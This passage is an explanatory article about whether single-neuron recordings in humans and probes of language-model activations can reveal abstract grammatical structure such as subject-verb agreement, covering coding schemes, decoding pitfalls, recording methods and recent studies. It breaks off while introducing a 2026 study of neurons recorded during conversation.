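# Can single-neuron recordings and probes reveal abstract linguistic structure?

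## What would it mean for a neuron to encode grammar?

A listener who understands a sentence keeps track of its sounds and the meanings of its words, but also of which words are nouns or verbs, which words belong together in a phrase, who did what to whom, and which words have to match in form. These latter properties make up the sentence's abstract linguistic structure. Linguists have described them in great detail, mostly by studying which sentences speakers accept or reject, but these descriptions don't explain how a physical system keeps track of them.

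Researchers in two fields now look for this structure inside systems that use language. Neurophysiologists record the electrical activity of single neurons, the brain's signalling cells, in people listening, reading or talking. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, examine the numbers that a large language model computes as it processes text. Researchers in both fields write that a cell or pattern of activity "encodes" a piece of grammar. The word covers several claims, some much easier to establish than others.

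### One sentence and its grammar

Each word in the sentence *The keys to the cabinet rattle* belongs to a word class: "keys" and "cabinet" are nouns, "rattle" is a verb, "to" is a preposition and "the" is a determiner. The surrounding words determine the class, since words with the same spelling and sound can belong to different classes. For example, "rattle" is a noun in "a baby can shake a rattle", and "keys" is a verb in "a clerk keys in a number".

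The words also group into phrases, and the phrases sit inside one another. Linguists call this constituency and often show it with brackets:

[ [The keys [to [the cabinet]]] [rattle] ]

One sign that the grouping is real is that "they" can replace the whole of "the keys to the cabinet", giving *They rattle*. No single word can stand in for "cabinet rattle", although those two words are neighbours. Embedding depth is the number of phrases that enclose a word, counting the sentence itself. In this bracketing "keys" has a depth of two, "cabinet" a depth of four, and "rattle" a depth of two again, so the depth drops sharply just before the verb, where several phrases close at once. (Grammarians disagree about how many brackets to draw, so the exact counts depend on the theory.)

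A dependency analysis describes the same sentence using only links between pairs of words, without phrases. "Keys" is linked directly to "rattle" as its subject, even though the two words are four positions apart. "Cabinet" attaches to "keys" through "to" and has no direct link to the verb, although it stands right next to it.

That link is visible in agreement. A plural subject takes "rattle" and a singular one takes "rattles", whatever other nouns appear in the sentence, as *Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of the Processing of Syntactic Constraints* illustrates with an example about keys and cabinets. The rule also holds at any distance. *Attraction Effects for Verbal Gender and Number Are Similar but Not Identical* gives an example with twenty-five words between "the fencers" and "are", and draws the standard conclusion that speakers organise sentences as a hierarchy, although they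 have to utter them as a string. Number is also abstract in that it isn't tied to a particular letter. English marks most plural nouns with an *s*, but in present-tense verbs the *s* marks the singular, so a detector that used the letter to identify plurals would label verbs backwards.

People sometimes make mistakes with subject-verb agreement. *Implicit Prosody and Cue-based Retrieval* describes an experiment by Bock and Miller in which participants heard the beginning of a sentence, repeated it and completed it. They chose the wrong verb form far more often after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The keys to the cabinet". A nearby plural noun makes people more likely to use a plural verb, even when the grammar requires a singular one.

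Suppose an experimenter is looking for a neuron that encodes the number of the subject, and finds a cell that fires more during *The keys to the cabinets rattle* than during *The key to the cabinet rattles*. The cell might be responding to the number of the subject, the number of the noun nearest the verb, or how many things the listener is picturing. To separate the first two, the experimenter needs sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number, such as those beginning "the keys to the cabinet" and "the key to the cabinets".

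### Activity in a brain and in a transformer

A neuron sends signals as brief electrical pulses called spikes. One spike from a cell looks much like the next, so researchers usually count them. The firing rate is the count divided by the length of the time window, so six spikes in 300 milliseconds is a rate of 20 spikes per second. If a cell averages 20 spikes per second after plural subjects and 10 after singular ones, its rate carries some information about grammatical number. Rate is only one feature that might matter. De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) list others in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, including the timing of the first spikes, the phase at which a cell fires, synchrony between cells, and the pattern across a large group.

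Most current language models are transformers, a type of artificial neural network. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) summarizes how they work. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. (These embeddings are unrelated to embedding depth, the count of enclosing phrases.) A stack of layers then updates the list, one layer at a time. Components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens, so the list for "game" becomes different in a text about sport than in a text about poaching. At the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

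A unit is one number in the list that makes up a layer's activity. Machine-learning researchers often call it a "neuron" too, which can cause confusion with brain cells.

In the running example, a model that reads from left to right has to choose between "rattle" and "rattles" using its activations at "cabinet". If it chooses correctly for the right reason, information about "keys" must have reached that position.

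A direction is a weighted combination of units. If the activity is the list h = (h₁, h₂, …, h_d) and the weights are w = (w₁, w₂, …, w_d), the position of h along the direction w is

w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d.

A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. The same arithmetic works for a group of neurons, with firing rates in place of unit activations. Much interpretability work assumes that a model's activity is a sum of vectors, one for each property the model represents. Zhang and McCoy (2026) state this as the linear representation hypothesis in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. Simply adding the vectors for "plural" and "singular" would not record which of the two nouns was plural. Zhang and McCoy propose to fill this kind of gap with tensor products, which bind each item to its role.

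### Local, sparse and distributed codes

A neural code specifies which pattern of activity corresponds to which item of information (Foldiak and Endres, 2008, *Sparse coding*). In a local code, one neuron or unit, or very few, stands for one property. The strictest version is the "grandmother cell", which would respond to only one person or idea. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers as saying that the key claim is that a unit codes for one familiar thing and doesn't directly contribute to representing anything else. In a distributed code, a pattern over many neurons represents the property, and each neuron also takes part in other patterns.

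*Optimal Localist and Distributed Coding of Spatiotemporal Spike Patterns Through STDP* distinguishes local from distributed codes by how many different things one neuron responds to, not by how many neurons respond. By this definition, a brain with a thousand identical copies of a "plural subject" cell would still have a local code for plural subjects. The paper also explains why it is hard to tell from recordings which kind of code a brain uses. Experimenters can test only a limited set of stimuli, responses are noisy, and the threshold for calling something a response is arbitrary.

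Sparse codes lie in between. Only a small share of the neurons is active at any one time, though usually more than one. A common measure, which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies to units in a model of vision, runs from 0 to 1:

s = (1 − (Σrᵢ)² / (N Σrᵢ²)) / (1 − 1/N),

where rᵢ is the activity of neuron i and N is the number of neurons. With a hundred neurons, one active neuron gives 1, ten equally active neurons give about 0.91, and a hundred equally active neurons give 0. The formula also works the other way round, for one neuron over many stimuli, and then it measures how rarely that neuron responds.

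The best-known human examples of sparse responses come from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports that responsive cells there react on average to 1–3% of the pictures shown. One cell in the hippocampus fired 45% of its spikes in the session in response to a picture of Stonehenge.

Grammar does not fit this picture well. A cell that responds only to Stonehenge is nearly always silent because Stonehenge rarely comes up, but a cell that responds only to plural subjects would be active in a large share of sentences. It would score badly on sparseness even though it was completely local. Rare firing is therefore a poor sign that a cell encodes a grammatical property, and the better test is whether the cell's activity changes with anything besides that property.

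When one neuron responds to several properties at once, neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Nastase and colleagues expect to find it everywhere in language because, on their view, no single unit in a brain or a model hosts a clean concept or rule. Localists such as Bowers hold that one can interpret the output of a single unit. Spratling and Johnson (2004), in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, think this opposition is overdrawn, because neurons respond to particular patterns of input in both local and distributed coding. They argue that one population should be able to learn both kinds of code, as the task requires. If they are right, the code could differ across parts of grammar, with a local code for number, for example, and a distributed one for embedding depth.

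### Two neurons, two codes

A small calculation shows how much depends on the choice of code, and how little of that code an outside observer may be able to see. Let number be +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and let tense be +1 for present and −1 for past. Suppose all four combinations are equally common and there are only two neurons, A and B. Each neuron's value is its firing rate minus its average rate, so it can be negative.

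In code 1, neuron A carries number and neuron B carries tense. In code 2, each neuron carries a blend:

A = (number + tense)/√2 and B = (number − tense)/√2.

| Sentence | Number | Tense | Code 1: A, B | Code 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet rattle | +1 | +1 | +1, +1 | +1.41, 0 |
| The keys to the cabinet rattled | +1 | −1 | +1, −1 | 0, +1.41 |
| The key to the cabinet rattles | −1 | +1 | −1, +1 | 0, −1.41 |
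| The key to the cabinet rattled | −1 | −1 | −1, −1 | −1.41, 0 |

A linear readout is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. In code 1 the sum that gives number is simply A. In code 2 it is (A + B)/√2, and substituting the definitions shows that tense cancels and number remains:

(A + B)/√2 = (number + tense + number − tense)/2 = number.

So number comes out perfectly from both codes. The same goes for tense, with (A − B)/√2.

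Single neurons look quite different in the two codes. In code 1, A's correlation with number is 1 and B's is 0. In code 2, each neuron's correlation with number is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and its correlation with tense is just as strong (but negative for B), so neither neuron is selective for number or tense. A is at zero in half of all sentences, and in those sentences the subject is equally likely to be singular or plural. The best possible guess about number from A alone is therefore right 75% of the time.

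Code 2 is code 1 rotated by 45 degrees and reflected, so the four sentences form a square of the same size in both. In both research fields, an experimenter who measures only how well a linear readout performs therefore cannot distinguish a local code from a distributed one. The readout's weights can distinguish them in this toy case, because they fall on one neuron in code 1 and spread evenly over both neurons in code 2.

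Looking at one neuron at a time can also mislead. Suppose the brain uses code 2, and an experimenter presents only present-tense sentences. Neuron A's response is then 1.41 for "keys" and 0 for "key", while neuron B's is 0 for "keys" and −1.41 for "key". Both seem to be number neurons, and the experimenter won't discover the mistake without varying the tense.

Code 2 mixes properties by adding them, which is simpler than what physiologists usually find. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that purely additive mixing has appeared only marginally in recordings. Many authors reserve the term "mixed selectivity" for nonlinear mixing. A nonlinear neuron might fire strongly when the subject is plural and the tense is present, and stay quiet for the other three sentences. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity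 supports reliable neural computation*, write that in the sensory, decision-making and motor areas where researchers have seen mixing, properties almost always combine nonlinearly to some degree. Language models usually have to represent far more than two properties, perhaps more than they have units, and could store them as overlapping directions (superposition).

### Present, readable, used

The statement that a neuron, or a group of neurons, encodes the grammatical number of the subject can mean that the information is present in the activity, that it is present in a form that is easy to read, or that the system uses it. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

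Presence has an exact definition. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once Y is known. Grammatical number in the toy example has an entropy of one bit. In code 1, neuron A supplies the whole bit and B supplies nothing. In code 2, each neuron supplies half a bit, because each determines the number in half of the sentences, and together they supply the whole bit. A property counts as present if the activity supplies any information about it. To show that a property is present, a researcher has to show that some procedure, however complicated, can predict it from the activity better than chance on sentences the procedure was not fitted to, and that no other property, such as the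 number of the nearest noun, explains the success.

This is a weak claim. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, quote a remark that the cells carrying signals out of the retina already contain all the information the visual system can act upon. That information is just not in a convenient format. The same should be true of hearing. The auditory nerve's response to *The keys to the cabinet rattle* contains whatever information the sound carries about the subject's number, but nobody would say that the auditory nerve knows grammar.

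Readability concerns the format of information, and it depends on the reader. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes this for language models. A researcher picks a family of probes, which are small models that map activity to a probability for each value of the property. The researcher then fits one probe on some of the data and scores it on the rest. What counts as usable information depends on the family chosen, which is usually linear. According to Ritchie and colleagues, this is because many neuroscientists regard a linear readout as a rough stand-in for what a single downstream neuron could do with its inputs in one step, and some of them define "explicit" information as information that a linear readout can recover.

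Agreement shows how information can be complete and still unreadable in this sense. Suppose a listener is checking whether a verb matches its subject, and one neuron carries the number of the subject (s) and another the number of the verb (v), each as +1 or −1. Together they determine whether the sentence is correct, but no threshold on a weighted sum of the two can separate correct sentences from faulty ones. The sum would have to be above the threshold both when s and v are +1 and when they are −1. Those two sums average zero, so the threshold must be below zero. The sums for the two mismatched cases would have to be below the threshold, but they also average zero, so the threshold would have to be above zero as well, which is impossible.

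If the population also includes one nonlinearly mixed neuron that carries the product s × v, a decoder can read the answer directly. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes the same situation in a navigation task, where the rewarded direction depended on an either-or combination of two cues. A linear decoder can recover the direction from cells that mix the two cues nonlinearly, but not from cells that each carry only one. *Neural population coding* makes the general point that nonlinear mixing lets later areas extract more kinds of information with simple sums.

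A claim of readability needs a simple readout that succeeds on new sentences, and it should name the kind of readout. Ritchie and colleagues argue that such success does not show that the brain reads the information too, an inference they call the decoder's dictum. Their best example comes from brain scans of people watching moving patterns. In one study, classifiers recovered the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex, but with only 65% accuracy from V5, also called MT+. Yet V5 is the region specialised for motion, and most of its cells respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. The classifiers had presumably found a regularity in the data that has little to do with how the brain handles motion.

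A classifier's failure to decode a property is also inconclusive. In macaques, a classifier could not tell from scans of the anterior face-processing regions which face the animal was seeing, although single-neuron recordings show that those regions carry strong information about face identity.

Some of this trouble is specific to scanners, because each point in a scan pools the activity of tens of thousands of cells. Recording individual neurons, or reading the units of a language model, avoids that problem but not a deeper one. A classifier is fitted with whatever weights work best for the experimenter, and nothing guarantees that any later part of the system combines the same signals in the same way. De-Wit and colleagues describe the error as treating the experimenter as the receiver of the signal, when the receiver that matters is the rest of the brain. In their comparison with a thermostat,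 an engineer could measure the current in its wire perfectly and still misunderstand the device if the heater responded to the timing of pulses rather than the level of the current.

Use is the strongest of these claims, and probably the one most readers have in mind when they hear that a neuron encodes grammar. Yetman illustrates the difference between carrying information and using it with a street map. A map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about the kinds of ink available at the factory that printed it, but a walker uses only the information about the streets. On his account, an internal state represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Nastase and colleagues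 warn that recovering something resembling dependency links from a language model's attention heads does not show that the heads compute with a dependency grammar.

Behaviour alone can provide some evidence that the brain uses the information we decode from it. For example, one could test whether a readout of subject number fails when a speaker makes an agreement error such as "The key to the cabinets rattle". In a similar study of shape perception, discussed by Ritchie and colleagues, a shape's category could be decoded from two visual regions. Only one region's decoding depended on whether the participant answered correctly, so that region is the more likely source of the answer. Ritchie and colleagues still consider such results insufficient, because a region can hold information that correlates with behaviour while the brain acts on a reformatted copy elsewhere.

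The direct test is an intervention, which means changing the internal activity and observing what the system does. If an experimenter moves the activity from plural to singular and leaves everything else unchanged, the system should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "rattles". An intervention, like a readout, has to use the right code. In code 1, the experimenter would change neuron A by −2. In code 2, the experimenter would change A and B by −1.41 each. Silencing A alone in code 2 would damage both number and tense, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that A had little to do with number.

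Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* tests whether a language model uses information by removing it, and also requires that the activity encoding the information be capable of being wrong. Harding's example is a model that rejects the grammatical sentence *John danced waltzes across the room*, perhaps because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Saying that the model misjudged the word class explains the failure by an incorrect internal state. Agreement errors could be explained in the same way. Suppose the state that normally tracks the subject's number is set to "plural" after "The key to the cabinets", the speaker or model then produces "rattle", and resetting that state restores "rattles". The state would then account for mistakes as well as correct sentences, which we would have no particular reason to expect of a mere correlate of the subject's number.

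## How are single neurons recorded in people, and what do they encode about sounds and words?

To record the spikes of one neuron, an electrode has to sit within roughly a tenth of a millimetre of the cell. Surgeons implant such electrodes in people only for medical treatment or in trials of medical devices. Researchers who study language in single neurons therefore work with patients, often for only a few minutes, and usually at a site that someone else chose for other reasons.

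### Patients and electrodes

People whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs sometimes spend a week or two in hospital with electrodes in their brains, while doctors wait for seizures to find out where they start. Many hospitals use the Behnke-Fried electrode, a thin shaft with large contacts for the clinical recording and a bundle of about eight microwires at its tip. The microwires can reach single neurons deep in the brain, most often in the medial temporal lobe, where many seizures begin, but they pick up few cells. In *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2024) recorded from 392 microwires over 49 sessions and found 307 signals, some from single neurons and others from small groups, that rose above baseline during a reading task.

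Other recordings take place in the operating theatre. Surgeons keep some patients awake to check their speech and movement while removing a tumour or epileptic tissue, or placing a deep brain stimulator, an implant that treats disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Researchers can use a few minutes of such an operation to insert a Neuropixels electrode, a silicon needle 10 millimetres long and 70 micrometres wide. It has 960 contacts, can record from 384 of them at a time, and can sample every layer of the cortex with a single insertion.

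Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, used Neuropixels probes to record 685 neurons at nine sites in eight patients, with 37 to 117 neurons per site. Recordings typically lasted 10 to 15 minutes. The probes went only into tissue that surgeons were about to remove, and in all but one case electrical stimulation had indicated that the site was not critical for language. This is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the recordings less likely to include some of the tissue of most interest to linguists.

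Neuropixels probes have greatly increased the number of neurons recorded per session. In *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution*, Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2024) used both Neuropixels and an older method, in which the team lowers up to five tungsten electrodes in tiny steps until they reach a cell. The older method recorded an average of 5.4 neurons per session, and Neuropixels recorded 51.3.

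People with paralysis receive implants for research, in trials of devices that turn brain activity into cursor movements, text or speech. The usual implant is the Utah array, a chip about 4 millimetres square with around a hundred short needles that surgeons press into the surface of the cortex. It can stay in place for years, so a volunteer can work through thousands of sentences. The trial team chooses a site that will help the device work, usually an area that controls movement.

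| | Behnke-Fried microwires | Neuropixels | Utah array |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | A small cluster of points, often deep in the brain | A line through the full depth of the cortex | A 4 mm patch, up to about 1.5 mm deep |
| Neurons | A few per bundle | Dozens, sometimes over 100, per insertion | Tens to around 100, varying by day |
| Recording time | Sessions over one or two weeks | Usually 10–15 minutes | Months to years |
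| Who chooses the site | Doctors, by where seizures may start | Surgeons, by the planned operation | The trial team, by the needs of the device |

These limits matter more for grammar than for sounds. A patient who listens for eight minutes hears thousands of consonants, but very few sentences like *The keys to the cabinet rattle*, where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb, unless the experimenter deliberately includes them.

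### From voltage to spikes

An electrode measures a voltage, and every active cell nearby adds to it. Spike sorting means deciding which cell each spike came from. Dijksterhuis and colleagues used a fairly typical procedure. They first filtered the signal to keep only its fast fluctuations and marked each moment when the voltage crossed a threshold of about six times its typical deviation. Next they cut out the short waveform around each crossing, and software grouped the waveforms by shape. Shape helps separate the cells because one cell's spikes look alike at a given electrode but differ from those of a cell at another distance or angle. Finally, a researcher inspected the groups by eye and merged, split or discarded the doubtful ones.

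Physiologists check the sorting by looking at the time between spikes, since a neuron needs a moment after each spike before it can fire again. If a group contains many spikes that follow each other almost instantly, it must include more than one cell. In Dijksterhuis and colleagues' data, 0.34% of the intervals between spikes were shorter than 3 milliseconds in the groups they accepted as single neurons, compared with 1.7% in the groups they classed as mixtures. For Neuropixels recordings, software also has to estimate and correct for the brain's movement before sorting, because each heartbeat and breath shifts the cells relative to the contacts.

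Researchers can also skip sorting the spikes by cell and count all threshold crossings together. This is quick and, for many purposes, loses little information. Jamali and colleagues decoded word meanings about as well from unsorted spikes as from sorted ones.

Sorting is essential, though, for deciding whether a code is local or distributed. Suppose a wire lies between two cells, one that fires for plural subjects and one for the past tense. The count of threshold crossings will go up for both properties, just as it would for a single neuron with mixed selectivity. Poor sorting creates a weaker form of the same illusion, which is one reason careful researchers call their sorted cells "putative" neurons.

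### Predicting a neuron's activity from speech

In continuous speech, a listener can hear several words in a second, each with its own sounds, pitch, loudness and meaning. Averaging a neuron's activity after every plural noun would therefore include responses to whatever came just before and after the noun. The temporal receptive field model, a type of encoding model, is designed to separate these overlapping responses.

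The experimenter first writes down each property of the speech as a series of numbers over time. A property such as "nasal consonant" is 1 where an *m* or *n* occurs and 0 elsewhere, while pitch takes a value at every moment. The model then predicts activity at time t as a weighted sum of the properties at surrounding times:

x̂(t) = x₀ + Σ_f Σ_τ β(τ, f) · S(f, t − τ).

Here x̂(t) is the predicted firing rate, x₀ is a constant, S(f, t − τ) is the value of property f at a lag of τ before t, and β(τ, f) is the weight for that property at that lag. If nasals have a weight of 5 at a lag of 100 milliseconds and zero at all other lags, the predicted rate rises by 5 spikes per second 100 milliseconds after each nasal. Responses to other properties add to this. Leonard and colleagues used 44 properties and a window from 300 milliseconds before t to 100 milliseconds after it. At 100 samples per second,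 the rate they used for pitch, that comes to about 1,800 weights per neuron.

With so many weights and only minutes of data, an ordinary fit would mostly learn noise. Ridge regression avoids this by choosing the weights that minimise

Σ_t (x(t) − x̂(t))² + λ Σ β²,

where x(t) is the measured rate. The second term penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. When two properties usually occur together, ridge regression tends to share the weight between them, so a sizeable weight on its own is poor evidence that a neuron encodes that property.

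Leonard and colleagues fitted the model to 80% of the data, used it to predict the neuron's activity in the remaining 20%, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and measured activity. They repeated this for 50 random splits. For comparison, they fitted the same model after shifting the activity relative to the speech by up to half a second. They counted a neuron as encoding something only if the model fitted to the aligned data scored higher than at least 47 of the 50 fitted to misaligned data.

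To find out what the neuron encodes, they removed one class of properties at a time, refitted the model and measured how much worse the fit became. For example, if the full model explains 10% of the variation in a neuron's activity and the model without pitch explains 6%, pitch uniquely accounts for 4%. This measure is cautious because it leaves out variation that either of two properties could explain. If loudness and sentence onset nearly always coincide, removing either one may barely worsen the fit, even though removing both would worsen it a lot.

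Removing a property from the model to see whether the fit worsens protects much less against confounds the experimenter left out than against those included. For example, speakers tend to slow down at the end of a phrase. If a neuron responds to that slowing, and the model includes phrase endings but not speaking rate, removing phrase endings will worsen the fit and the neuron will appear to encode syntax. The other properties in the model are therefore the first thing to check when a study reports a neuron tuned to grammar.

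### Speech sounds across the cortex

Leonard and colleagues recorded neurons in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip along the side of the brain that is critical for perceiving speech. Their patients listened to 110 short sentences and heard ten of them ten times each. Of the 685 neurons, 420 responded to speech, and a model predicted the activity of 287 better than chance.

The predictions were modestly accurate, with an average correlation of 0.18 (about 3% of the variation) and a best of 0.55 (about 30%). Noise must explain part of the shortfall, since single neurons fire erratically and most sentences were played only once. The neurons' nonlinear responses also explain part of it, since a deep neural network predicted most neurons' activity from the raw sound better than a linear model did.

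Even so, individual cells were clearly selective. Some fired for nasals, others for *s*-like sounds or for vowels made with the tongue high and forward. Each of these cells responded to a group of sounds pronounced in similar ways, rather than to a single consonant or vowel. Other cells tracked pitch relative to the speaker's own range, or fired whenever a sentence began after silence, whatever its first sound.

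Neighbouring cells often encoded different properties, unlike in the primary auditory cortex, where neurons stacked on top of one another prefer much the same frequency. Each site in the study had a dominant kind of property (pitch at four sites, groups of consonants or vowels at four, onsets at one), but it accounted for only 25–62% of the uniquely explained variation there. At three of the four pitch sites, pitch was encoded significantly more strongly near the surface, and consonants and vowels more strongly further down. A large contact on the surface would blend the responses of these different cells.

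I would not call this a strictly local code, since some neurons had substantial weights for several kinds of property. But most had only a few, which gives some support to the view that single neurons have roles we can name, at least for sounds. The 44 properties included how predictable each word was, partly as estimated by the language model GPT-2, but no word classes, phrases or grammatical roles. If a neuron tracked phrases, this analysis could only have shown it as tracking one of the properties that were included.

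### Planning a word

In *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024) used Neuropixels probes to record 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five patients during operations to implant stimulators. The patients produced a total of 4,263 words in a structured speaking task, and the main analysis used activity from the half second before each word.

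In that half second, 127 neurons (46.7%) carried information about the word's phonemes, its consonants and vowels. Of these, 56 were tuned to particular groups of phonemes, such as consonants made with the lips. In another analysis, 68 neurons (25%) responded to particular syllables. They responded less when the sounds of their preferred syllable were reversed or split between two syllables. Another 31 neurons (11.4%) changed their activity when the word contained a prefix or suffix, which are both kinds of morpheme (a meaningful part of a word).

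Of the 90 neurons selective for any of these properties, 46 carried information about more than one. Speaking and listening mostly involved different neurons. In the three patients who also heard the words, 37 of 126 neurons were selective for phonemes during listening, but only 10 were selective both during listening and while planning to speak.

Decoders using the whole set of neurons could also predict features of the coming word. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 for phonemes, 0.67 for syllables and 0.76 for the presence of a prefix or suffix. The prefix-and-suffix decoder did best about 405 milliseconds before speech, the phoneme decoder at 195 and the syllable decoder at 70. This order fits theories in which speakers retrieve a word's morphemes (its meaningful parts) before working out its sounds, though the timing estimates for morphemes and syllables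 are uncertain by more than 60 milliseconds.

The morpheme result comes closest to grammar, but it doesn't show that particular neurons encode tense or plural. The comparison pooled prefixes with suffixes, so the "-ed" of "directed", which marks tense, counted together with the "re-" of "retry", which changes the verb's meaning. The analysis controlled for word length, but words with affixes may also differ from plain words in frequency, word class and typical sounds. A better test of tense would include irregular verbs such as "sang", which is past tense but has no suffix. Khanna and colleagues state that they did not test how speakers arrange words in sentences.

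### Cells for people and cells for kinds of word

The most striking examples of abstraction in single neurons come from the medial temporal lobe, where concept cells respond to a particular person or thing in whatever form it appears. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes the original description of a cell in the hippocampus that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes another cell that fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not for 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. A photograph and a spoken name share no physical properties, so what these cells encode must be abstract.

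Localists have good reason to like these cells, but they are not quite one-concept cells. The Winfrey cell also fired, more weakly, for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The Aniston cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Each concept must also have many cells. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who discovered these cells, reasoned that if each concept had only one, the chance of finding it would be close to zero (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

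Jamali and colleagues looked for neurons in the left prefrontal cortex that respond to a whole category of meanings. They recorded 287 neurons in 13 patients, who each heard about 130 sentences on average. To sort the words by meaning without relying on their own judgement, they represented each word as a ready-made embedding of 300 numbers and used an algorithm to group the embeddings. This produced nine categories, including actions, objects, food, animals and names.

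The recordings included 48 neurons that were selective for meaning: 19 of 133 recorded with tungsten electrodes and 29 of 154 with Neuropixels. Of the 19 tungsten neurons, 16 preferred just one category, though only partially. On an index from 0 (equal responses to all categories) to 1 (responses to only one), the selective neurons averaged 0.32 in the tungsten recordings and 0.42 with Neuropixels. A decoder using all 19 tungsten neurons picked the right category for new words 31% of the time, where chance was 11%. A decoder trained on sentences was also correct for 28% of words in short stories.

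The categories do not fully separate meaning from word class. The examples of food and animals are nouns, while the examples of actions ("walked", "ran" and "threw") are all verbs. A neuron that prefers food to animals therefore can't be responding to word class, but one that prefers actions might be responding to verbs in general, and actions affected more neurons than any other category. The method could not settle this by looking at words with two classes, because it gave each spelling one fixed embedding, so "rattle" would have fallen in the same category in "the keys rattle" and "a baby's rattle".

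### When the sentence matters

Most of these results might look the same if patients heard or said words one at a time. In several tests, Jamali and colleagues found that the rest of the sentence did affect how neurons responded.

In one test, seven patients heard the words of the sentences in scrambled order, such as "to pirate with in bike took is one". The nine meaning-selective neurons available for this comparison became less selective, dropping from 0.34 to 0.19 on the index. The drop was smaller in the Neuropixels recordings, from 0.39 to 0.29. Average firing rates stayed about the same, so the researchers doubted that the patients had just stopped paying attention.

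I think this result is real but hard to interpret. The neurons were chosen for the comparison because they were selective during sentences, and a group picked for high scores in one condition will tend to score lower in another by chance. More importantly, scrambling a sentence destroys its overall meaning and the listener's ability to guess what comes next, as well as its grammar. Any of these could have helped the neurons distinguish categories.

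The decoder was more accurate for more predictable words. Jamali and colleagues used a small language model to estimate how surprising each word was given the words before it. The decoder chose the right category 26% of the time for the most predictable tenth of the words and 10% of the time, no better than guessing, for the least predictable tenth. But a single number for surprise combines different reasons a word can be predictable. After "the keys to the", a listener can use grammar to expect a noun or an adjective, and knowledge of keys to expect "cabinet" or "car".

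Their test with words that sound alike shows that the neurons weren't merely responding to sound. The neurons' activity differed more between "son" and "sun" than between words from the same category that sound different, such as "son" and "dad". But "son" and "sun" are both nouns, so the difference between them has nothing to do with word class.

The pronoun study instead used concept cells to see whom a reader had in mind. According to PsyPost, patients read a sentence that introduced two characters, such as "Shrek and Fiona went to a restaurant", then one with a pronoun, such as "He ordered a drink", and then answered a question about who the pronoun referred to. Dijksterhuis and colleagues found that cells selective for one of the names became active again at a pronoun that referred to the same character. In ScienceAlert's example, a "Shrek" cell fired at "he" after a sentence about Shrek,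 but not at "she", and not at "he" if Shrek had not been mentioned.

That last comparison shows that the cell's response to "he" depended on an earlier sentence and on the reader connecting the pronoun to it, rather than on the word alone. This is the clearest case here of a neuron that needs context. But the reader can make the connection without analysing the sentence's structure, by remembering who was mentioned and picking the one who is male.

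The same cells could be used to test syntax if sentence structure, rather than gender, determined who the pronoun refers to. In "Shrek's brother blamed himself", "himself" has to mean the brother. Shrek is also male and has just been named, but his position in the structure rules him out. In "Shrek's brother blamed him", "him" can mean Shrek but not the brother. If a Shrek cell did not fire at "himself" but fired at "him", memory and gender could not explain the difference. That would show that grammar had affected the cell, but the cell would still represent Shrek, and the neurons that work out the structure could be elsewhere.

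## Have neurons tuned to grammar been found in the human brain?

Two large sets of single-neuron recordings published in June 2026 seem to conflict on this question. *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (Cai, Kfir and colleagues, 2026) reports neurons, recorded during conversation, whose activity varied with the grammar of what the speakers were about to say. *Modality-Specific and Amodal Language Processing by Single Neurons* (Lakretz, Friedmann and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from almost twice as many neurons while people read and heard short sentences. The team found cells for particular letters and speech sounds, but none selective for a single grammatical property.

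The results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams recorded different parts of the brain during different activities and defined grammar neurons differently. Researchers who record free conversation can easily mistake a response to something else for a response to grammar, and those who use only a few short sentences and sparse electrodes can easily miss neurons that are tuned to grammar.

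### Neurons that anticipate the grammar of speech

Cai and colleagues worked with eight patients being monitored for severe epilepsy. Surgeons had placed small grids of microelectrodes in the patients' frontotemporal cortex, areas at the front and sides of the brain that matter for language. Dolan (2026) interviewed Cai and gives the main figures in *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*. Over 14 sessions, the team isolated 579 neurons while the patients answered open questions about their feelings, health, opinions and surroundings. Their unscripted answers came to 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences.

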